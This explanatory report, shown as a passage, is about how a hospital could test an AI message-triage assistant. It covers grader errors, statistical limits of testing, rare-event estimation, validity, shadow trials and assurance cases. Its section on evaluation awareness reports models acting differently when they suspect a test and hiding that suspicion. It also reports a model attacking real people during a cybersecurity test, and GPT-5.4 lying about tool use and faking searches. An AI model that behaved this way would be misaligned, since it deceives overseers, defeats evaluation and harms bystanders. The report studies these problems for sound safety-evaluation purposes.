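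*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can make results worse. The correction divides any mistake in the error rates by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, so a poor grader magnifies the mistake. A grader can also be much better at judging one model than another. On a set of biology questions, one grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate differed by 0.09 on one model's answers and by 0.38 on another's. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates to compare the two models on biology, the corrected figures could show the wrong model to be better, with high confidence. The hospital should therefore measure the grader's errors on this assistant's own outputs, and measure them separately for each version if it compares two.

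### How unreliable model graders are

Real graders are often worse than the invented one. Ghafouri took correct records of AI agents working with simulated patient files, inserted 416 known errors, and used six open models as graders to find them. When the graders saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged. When they saw everything the agent had done, they caught 84% of the faulty runs on average and flagged about 6% of the correct ones. Even so, if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best grader's warnings would be correct.

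Adding more graders of the same kind helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. The best single grader flagged faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than correct ones, and using all six together increased the difference to only about 85 points. Combining the graders' majority verdict with a program that checked fixed rules worked better, raising detection from 87% to 97%. For example, the program caught all 38 skipped laboratory tests, which the benchmark's original grader had accepted. The only grader trained specially on medicine missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, and the others missed none. Ghafouri inserted one artificial error at a time, so the percentages may differ for errors agents make on their own.

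Model graders can also favour their own company's models. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when its own company's model graded the answers, and close to last when other companies' models did. All four model graders were more lenient than the stricter of the independent clinicians, who disagreed with about a quarter of the verdicts on which all four graders agreed. A supplier that lets a model grade its own answers is therefore likely to report too few failures.

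The wording of the grader's instructions can also change its grades. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models several wordings of the same grading task. People who graded under the different wordings scored about 0.8 for agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.89 when the wording stayed the same, but only 0.4 on average when it changed. They graded more consistently when they had evidence to check an answer against than when they judged its general quality. The hospital should settle the wording of the grader's instructions before the test, and measure the grader's error rates again if anyone changes the wording.

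### Where testing runs out

Under the 3 ÷ n rule, a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many clean cases. The hospital can just about manage to test 600 urgent messages, but not the 60,000 it would need for a limit of one in 20,000. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours needs about 3 billion clean hours, which would take a thousand copies running day and night more than 340 years.

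Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that nobody could measure such reliability statistically. They also concluded that engineers can't estimate it by extrapolating from how quickly earlier faults disappeared, or by assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Ghafouri's six graders present a similar problem because their mistakes overlapped.

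Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993. They calculated that if someone starts with almost no opinion about a system and then sees it run for a thousand hours without a failure, they can justify only about an even chance that it will run for another thousand without one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest".

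Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A large commercial fleet can cover 275 million miles much faster, but it would expose the public to cars that have not yet been shown to be as safe as human drivers.

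Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can still measure software reliability in some useful cases, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The hospital's limit is one of the cases where measurement is feasible. Where the limit is too strict to test directly, researchers have tried to learn more from each test by using earlier evidence, making failures more common, or extrapolating.

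### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor uses this knowledge to state how likely each possible failure rate is, then updates those beliefs with the test results. But few assessors can justify a belief about every possible rate, and when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on their initial beliefs.

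Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only how confident they are that the failure rate already meets an ambitious goal, which is stricter than the limit. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions that fit this statement. After a clean test, these are that a good system only just meets the goal, and that a bad one is only just over the limit, which makes it hard to expose. The odds that the system is good are then

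odds after n clean cases = odds before × ((1 − goal) ÷ (1 − limit))^n

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the self-driving cars, with the goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. The table gives their results for 90% and 10% prior confidence. The 50% row and the hospital's figures use the same formula, and the goal for the hospital's assistant is one miss in 2,000.

| Confidence before the test that the system meets its goal | Miles without a fatal accident | Urgent messages without a miss |
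|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 166 |
| 50% | 273 million | 653 |
| 10% | 476 million | 1,140 |
| Ordinary calculation, with no prior evidence | 275 million | 598 |

A hospital with 90% prior confidence would save nurses from screening more than 40,000 messages, and one that began with 95% would need no test at all. The method therefore depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after long use. A car may also have a simple, separate subsystem that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify that subsystem by ordinary methods.

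The hospital's assistant has neither a comparable safety subsystem nor a long record. If a supplier claims 90%, that figure is mostly its own opinion of a product it wants to sell. The hospital would do better to rely on the results from the 600 messages, unless the supplier can show how similar assistants have performed at other hospitals.

The records also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. While it has no failures, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the log distinguishes the two types. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know its type can reach a much more optimistic conclusion than one who does. In one calculation,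 the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to get back to 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that something failed.

If the prior evidence is weaker, no number of further successes restores the 95%, because a sceptic could have believed that a good monitor never makes that type of error and would conclude from one such error that the monitor is bad. These are worst-case calculations with invented numbers, but the hospital can easily act on them by recording whether each error moved a message up or down.

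Salako and Muhammad also find that when the assessor isn't sure that results are independent, confidence rises during a long run without failures but eventually starts to fall. If failures come in clusters, even an unreliable system can go a long time without failing, so a very long clean run may only mean that the next cluster hasn't arrived.

### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure a rare failure. Testers make an altered copy of the model that fails much more often, and then correct for the alteration. If x is an answer from the altered copy,

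failure probability = average of F(x) × P(x) ÷ Q(x)

where F(x) is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't, and P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the altered copy give that answer. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, and the copy gives it once in ten. In 500 runs, the copy gives it about 50 times. Each counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 ordinary runs, the testers would probably have seen nothing.

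Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by changing the models' internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to get matching estimates. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital would have to ask its supplier to run the tests. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, on models that don't reason before answering.

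The copy also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it rarely produces one kind of failure, the testers may never see that kind, or may see it once with a weight so large that it makes the estimate unreliable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of a copy and spends more runs on partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

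A precise estimate of the failure rate for one question may not apply to another, even a rewording of the first. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times. For one request, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Testers can apply importance sampling to the inputs as well, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often finds no input that triggers the rarest failures, and so estimates their rate as zero.

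### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass or a fail reveals little about how close the system came to the other result. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query once. They found that the highest of these probabilities tends to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

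Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, which is less sensitive to one odd query than comparing two points.

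They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a system look safer than it is. An error of up to a factor of ten is acceptable for deciding whether a risk needs more work, but too large for deciding whether an assistant misses one urgent message in 200 or one in 400.

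Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but doesn't count other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method's predictions of whether any query would exceed a probability of 50% were correct three-quarters of the time.

The hospital's assistant suits this method because its answer is one word. If the supplier gives access to the model's probabilities, the hospital can read the chance of "routine" for each urgent message without running each one hundreds of times. It can then spot a message with a 30% chance of going to the wrong queue, even if that message went to the right one in the test.

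Jones and colleagues assume later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and they checked forecasts only for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. They suggest building the test set from past use, and OpenAI replays real conversations for a similar purpose. Past use can't represent an attacker who changes tactics or a new group of patients. If the hospital opens the inbox to its maternity ward, a forecast based on last year's messages won't cover a pregnant woman who reports a headache and flashing lights.

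## Checking whether test results predict behaviour in use

An assistant that misses none of 600 urgent messages has met the hospital's limit in a test, but it could still do worse once the hospital relies on it. There are three common reasons, and testers can check for each of them:

| Why a test can mislead | How to check |
|---|---|
| It measures something other than what its name suggests | Compare its results with other tests and with what happens in real work |
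| People change the result | Test the people and the system together |
| The model notices the test | Compare its behaviour with and without signs of a test |

### Construct validity

A test called "medical reasoning" may consist of exam questions that a model can answer from memory. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where psychologists cannot measure traits such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and describes several ways to judge a test's construct validity.

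The hospital would check content validity by asking whether a triage test covers every important kind of message, including those from pregnant patients. It would check predictive validity by asking whether assistants with higher scores go on to miss fewer emergencies. Convergent validity means the results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means they don't simply match the results of tests of something else. If ten assistants ranked in the same order on a triage test and a general reading test, the triage test might mostly measure reading.

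Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 39% relied at least partly on data chosen because it was easy to get, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

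These percentages are rough, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark can be good even if its authors never checked its validity, but a buyer who sees "safety: 94%" in a brochure shouldn't assume that anyone has checked what the 94% means. Researchers are starting to check existing benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines the convergent and discriminant validity of 56.

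A test can also measure an extra skill by accident, such as answering in a set format, which about a fifth of the benchmarks require. Bean and colleagues recommend testing that skill separately. They also warn about reusing human exams. One American mathematics competition bans calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score there wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

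The hospital's own test has a similar weakness. It measures how often the assistant agrees with nurses who have read the same message, while the hospital cares about whether patients with emergencies get help in time. To see how much these differ, the hospital could follow up 2,000 messages that nurses labelled routine. Suppose six of those patients came to the emergency department within two days with the problem they had written about, and nurses then reread their messages. Four contain no warning sign, so no reader could have recognised the emergency. In the other two, the nurses had overlooked a warning sign, and the test would have marked the assistant correct if it had overlooked the sign too.

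### Testing people and software together

Bean also led a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, of whether language models help members of the public make medical decisions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. The researchers assigned each of 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

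| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than the control group on either question. The conversations suggest two reasons. Many people left out important symptoms, so the models had less information than when they were given the whole scenario. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but people often didn't pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people described nearly the same headache, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

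The participants were acting out scenarios and weren't ill, and the models date from 2024, so newer ones may ask better questions. But the trial is strong evidence that a model's score alone can badly overstate what people achieve with it. The researchers also tried a cheaper test in which another language model played the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results didn't predict where people would fail.

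People can also distort a test in the other direction, by giving a system hints that it won't have in use. Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, sold a model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured as the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an accuracy of 0.63, where random guessing would give 0.5. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

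Another Michigan group found a likely reason in 2024. The model scored 0.87 when the researchers counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood test for infection. The model seems to have relied heavily on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and by then they had less need of a warning. Epic revised the model in 2022.

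The hospital's tests could go wrong in the same way. If a nurse added "call back today" to an old message before the hospital saved it, the assistant would get a hint in the test that it would never get with a new message. The testers have to use each message exactly as it arrived.

They also need to test the nurses, to see how much the label "routine" makes them skim. The hospital could give ten nurses 200 old messages each, with the assistant's labels visible on a random half. Both halves would include urgent messages that the assistant had marked routine. Suppose the nurses catch 90% of these when they can't see the label and 60% when they can. If the assistant marks ten urgent messages a year as routine, the nurses would leave four of them in the queue, compared with one if the hospital hid the labels. Nurses will probably read more carefully in an experiment than at the end of a long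 shift, so both catch rates are likely to be too high.

### When a model notices the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut the car's pollution only while the test lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look different from what users write. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves.

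In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. One of the findings, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), is that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

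The 96% figure shows only that the model raised the question of whether it was being tested. It may then have concluded that it was in real use, or suspected a test and carried on as usual. All of the runs were also tests, so without knowing how often the model raises the question in ordinary use, we can't tell how well it distinguishes tests from real use.

The more important property for a buyer is that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, a grader linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly explains how the model's behaviour changed. The objection is reasonable, because the audit makes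 the model look too safe if test awareness made it more careful, but could make it look too dangerous if it took risks because it thought nothing was real.

Testers can use a paired test to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, had already described the same pattern in earlier models, which did more covert harm when researchers reduced their awareness of the test and less when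 researchers increased it. OpenAI also accepts that awareness has already affected some behavioural test results.

A paired test can miss the problem if the model recognises both versions as tests. Fable 5.1 may have ignored the extra line because it treats tests like real work, or because it had already spotted the trap. Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't settle which explanation is right. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%). For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals. With that access, they can also steer a model, changing its internal activity directly to see whether it behaves differently when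 less aware of the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Developers sometimes dismiss such behaviour, but the paper's findings are good reasons not to. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may have caused it.

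An assistant that chooses between three queues has less opportunity to cheat than an agent that writes code, and there is no obvious reason for it to sort messages differently in a test. The hospital can still check for this by running a few hundred messages with and without a line announcing a test. It should also remove obvious clues such as "Case 14 of 300". The best protection is to test the assistant on real patients' messages in their original form.

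### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has built a test for chatbots on the same principle. In Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers replay real conversations with a model that the company hasn't released yet. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. The procedure has five steps:

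1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations, after removing names and other identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader, and use it to count each kind of misbehaviour. The result is the forecast.
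5. After release, use the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates with the forecast.

The last step is unusual, and it is valuable because it lets anyone with the data check whether the test predicted behaviour in use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered a first set of forecasts before the release in March 2026, then replaced it in April after making the replay more realistic. Nobody on the team had looked at the real outcomes by then, so the revised forecasts were still a fair test. However, they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding on the release.

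The table gives some of the results, as cases per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

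OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the forecast was ten cases in 100,000, for example, the real rate might be 15.

The researchers also compared the replay with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which it takes from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of banned content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts seven times (54%). Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where the prompts produced no unsafe answers from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replay would be right in nine out of ten cases and the prompts in seven. The three cases should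 still count in the replay's favour, because it detected changes that the prompts couldn't, but 13 cases are too few to show how large its advantage is.

A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The replay was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most for safety, which is true, but nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot.

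The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The replay predicted a large fall from the previous model's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

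To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replayed rates should have matched the real ones, but for the worst categories they didn't. Most of the largest errors therefore came from differences between the replay and the live product, such as how the model's tools worked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, but they will need another release to show that the fix works. The method did better at discovering calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. A search of replayed answers would have found it before that model's release.

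Replayed conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests were. The researchers showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests. Many of the traditional tests were easy to spot because they included exam questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which differs from whether it thinks about tests while it works. But GPT-5.2's reasoning while it worked showed a similar gap. It mentioned being in an evaluation in 26.8% of runs in tests designed to catch scheming, compared with 0.007% in the replay.

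Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and an unreleased agent could damage live systems. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could use the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past responses.

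Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried 100,000 public ones from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Tests with the public data identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for other kinds. This is unsurprising, because the WildChat conversations are old and mostly short, and 3% of them contain only a greeting.

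Sheahan and Carroll also used the public conversations to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these had scores from Petri, a tool that Anthropic built to look for serious misconduct such as deceiving people or undermining oversight. The two methods put the 11 in almost the same order, but Sheahan and Carroll don't know which of two explanations is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a model's tendency towards serious misconduct, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, in which case its discriminant validity is poor.

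The method is unlikely to find very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. The replay also covers a single answer, so it can't show how the user would have reacted, and many people in the medical trial went wrong at that stage. The sample leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files. OpenAI therefore continues to use attacks and targeted tests alongside the replay.

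### A shadow trial for the message sorter

The hospital can also replay its own messages, and should do this first because it takes little effort. The assistant gives one answer to each message, so the single-answer limit hardly matters. But unlike in normal use, the old messages are run in a batch at a quiet time, with a developer watching. In a shadow trial, the assistant sorts new messages as they arrive, and the hospital records its answers without using them, so patients' care doesn't change.

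The trial could work as follows:

- The supplier fixes the version and every setting for the whole trial.
- The hospital's real software sends the assistant each message on arrival, before any member of staff has opened it or added a note.
- The answers go into a log that the staff who handle messages can't see. If they could, their own judgements might drift towards the assistant's.
- Staff deal with messages as usual, and record how urgent each one is when they open it.
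- Two other nurses, who can't see anyone else's answers, label every message that either the staff or the assistant called urgent, and a random tenth of the rest.
- If the assistant marks a message urgent and nobody has opened it within an hour, an on-call nurse reads it.

As with the hospital's old records, the random tenth is there to find emergencies that everyone overlooked. The on-call nurse is there because it would be unethical to leave a warning about a possible heart attack in a log. The assistant's answer is recorded before the nurse calls, so the call doesn't affect the miss rate. It does shorten some patients' waits, and the hospital has to allow for that when estimating how long they would have waited without the assistant.

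The hospital would need about 16 weeks to collect the 600 urgent messages it needs, and about 60,000 messages would arrive in that time. If the staff or the assistant called 1,500 of them urgent, each of the two nurses would label about 7,350 messages, which would take about 60 hours at half a minute per message. Sixteen weeks also cover only part of the year, so if the hospital runs the trial in winter, it can add a replay of last summer's messages.

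The trial would give the hospital its best estimate of how often the assistant misses urgent messages, because the messages, their mix and the software are all real. It would also uncover faults that no set of test messages would reveal. For instance, the assistant might return no answer for messages with a photograph attached, or slow down every Monday morning, when most patients write. The trial would also show how much work the assistant creates. If it marks 5% of messages urgent, staff would have to deal with about 27 marked messages a day, of which only five or six are real emergencies.

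The hospital could also measure how long each urgent message waited before staff opened it. If the typical wait was five hours and the assistant flagged the message within seconds, it could save up to five hours. The real saving would be smaller, because staff would still have to open the urgent queue.

Because nobody uses the assistant's answers, the trial can't show what people would do with them. Staff who get 27 urgent flags a day might start to ignore them. The experiment with the ten nurses gives some idea of how labels affect attention, but only over a few hours. Once patients learn that software sorts their messages, some may also start mentioning chest pain to get a faster reply, which would make the operational profile measured in the trial inaccurate. The trial also can't show whether patients' health would improve, since the assistant has no effect on their care.

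Outcomes from the trial can still help the hospital check the nurses' labels, but it has to account for the care each patient received. If the nurses called a message routine and the patient is in intensive care two days later, the label may be wrong. But an urgent label may still be right even if the patient is fine two days later, because a doctor may have phoned within the hour and prevented an emergency.

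## Deciding whether the system may be used

By the end of the shadow trial, the hospital has a pass rate on edge cases, a log of attacks, a count of messages that changed queue, an upper bound on the miss rate and 16 weeks of records from live messages. It can't add these up because they measure different things. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single attribute can capture how much confidence a set of evidence justifies. But the medical director still has to decide whether the hospital may use the system. Safety engineers prepare for this decision by writing out the argument for release and agreeing in advance which results would prevent release.

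### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to its evidence and answers the known objections. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

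In a report for a British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe the parts of a safety case. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writer divides it into sub-claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one. The writer must also explain why the evidence supports each sub-claim, and why the sub-claims together are enough to support the top claim. Anything the writer asserts without support is an assumption.

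Engineers call an objection a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as an emergency that the assistant marked routine. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For example, if the hospital learns that the supplier had seen the test messages, the clean test result no longer shows that the assistant is good, though it may still be.

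### A short case for the message sorter

The hospital's top claim is that version 4.2 of the assistant is safe enough to move urgent messages up the queue at one clinic for six months. "Safe enough" means that it marks at most one in 200 urgent messages as routine and that no emergency waits longer because of the assistant. The results in this table are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Objection | Answer |
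|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cases: it recognises the known kinds of hidden emergency | It passed 143 of the 150 secret cases | All seven failures were in messages not written in English | Software sends those messages straight to a nurse |
| Attack tests: an outsider can't easily delay an emergency | In 2,400 attempts, testers never got an urgent message marked routine | Testers posing as vandals flooded the queue with false emergencies | After ten urgent flags in an hour, staff go back to reading messages in order of arrival |
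| Sensitivity: bad spelling rarely hides an emergency | 17 of 500 messages changed queue after testers added spelling mistakes, and 15 did when testers changed nothing | If 15 messages change queue by chance, an emergency could too | Software runs each message three times and keeps the most urgent answer |
| Failure rate: it marks at most one urgent message in 200 as routine | It missed none of 600 urgent messages in the shadow trial | Everyone may have overlooked some emergencies | The doctors narrowed the claim to emergencies that staff recognise |
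| Shadow trial: it works with the hospital's software, and staff can keep up | All 60,000 messages reached a queue, with about 13 urgent flags a day | Staff never saw the flags, so they may behave differently when they do | One clinic goes first, and a manager checks every week how long unflagged messages wait |

The objection about overlooked emergencies is the most serious. In the trial, the nurses read only a random tenth of the 58,500 messages that neither the staff nor the assistant called urgent. Even if they found no emergencies in that tenth, the 58,500 messages could have contained 28, because a random tenth would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The assistant could therefore have missed 28 of 628 urgent messages, or 4.5%, which is nine times the limit.

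To rule this out, each nurse would need another 440 hours to read the rest. The doctors instead narrowed the claim to emergencies that staff recognise when they open the message. This is reasonable only because the assistant never moves a message down and staff still read everything, so an emergency that nobody recognises waits no longer than it does now. A reviewer raised the objection while the hospital was planning the trial. If the doctors had narrowed the claim after seeing the results, they would have changed the test to suit the assistant.

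The case also assumes that the clinic's patients write much like the hospital's other patients, that the live system matches the tested one, and that staff will keep reading unflagged messages as quickly as before. The last assumption is the weakest, because managers may see the assistant as a chance to save staff time.

### Rules for accepting or refusing

The hospital wrote these rules before the trial:

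- The assistant must miss none of the 600 urgent messages.
- Staff must be able to switch it off within five minutes.
- A single lost message bars release.
- An urgent message marked routine in any test also bars release if the testers know the cause and the supplier has neither fixed it nor kept such messages away from the assistant.

The last two rules apply however rare the failure is. A lost message usually means that the software has a fault that will keep losing messages until somebody repairs it, and the hospital has no good reason to start using the assistant before then. The rules can't guarantee that the failure will never happen, since no test could show that. For less serious failures, the hospital can weigh how likely they are against how much harm they do, as *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes for risk-based tests of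 self-driving cars.

The hospital also does not accept more missed emergencies in exchange for higher average accuracy. Suppose a new version sorts 97% of all messages correctly, up from 95%, but misses 3% of urgent ones, up from 0.4%. It gets 4,000 more messages right each year but misses 60 emergencies instead of 8. A score averaged over all messages would rank the new version higher. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's page, similarly requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall.

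Refusing a useful assistant also harms patients, who then wait longer, but the doctors already took that into account when they chose the limit of one in 200. If they count that harm again when the results come in, they can excuse almost any failure.

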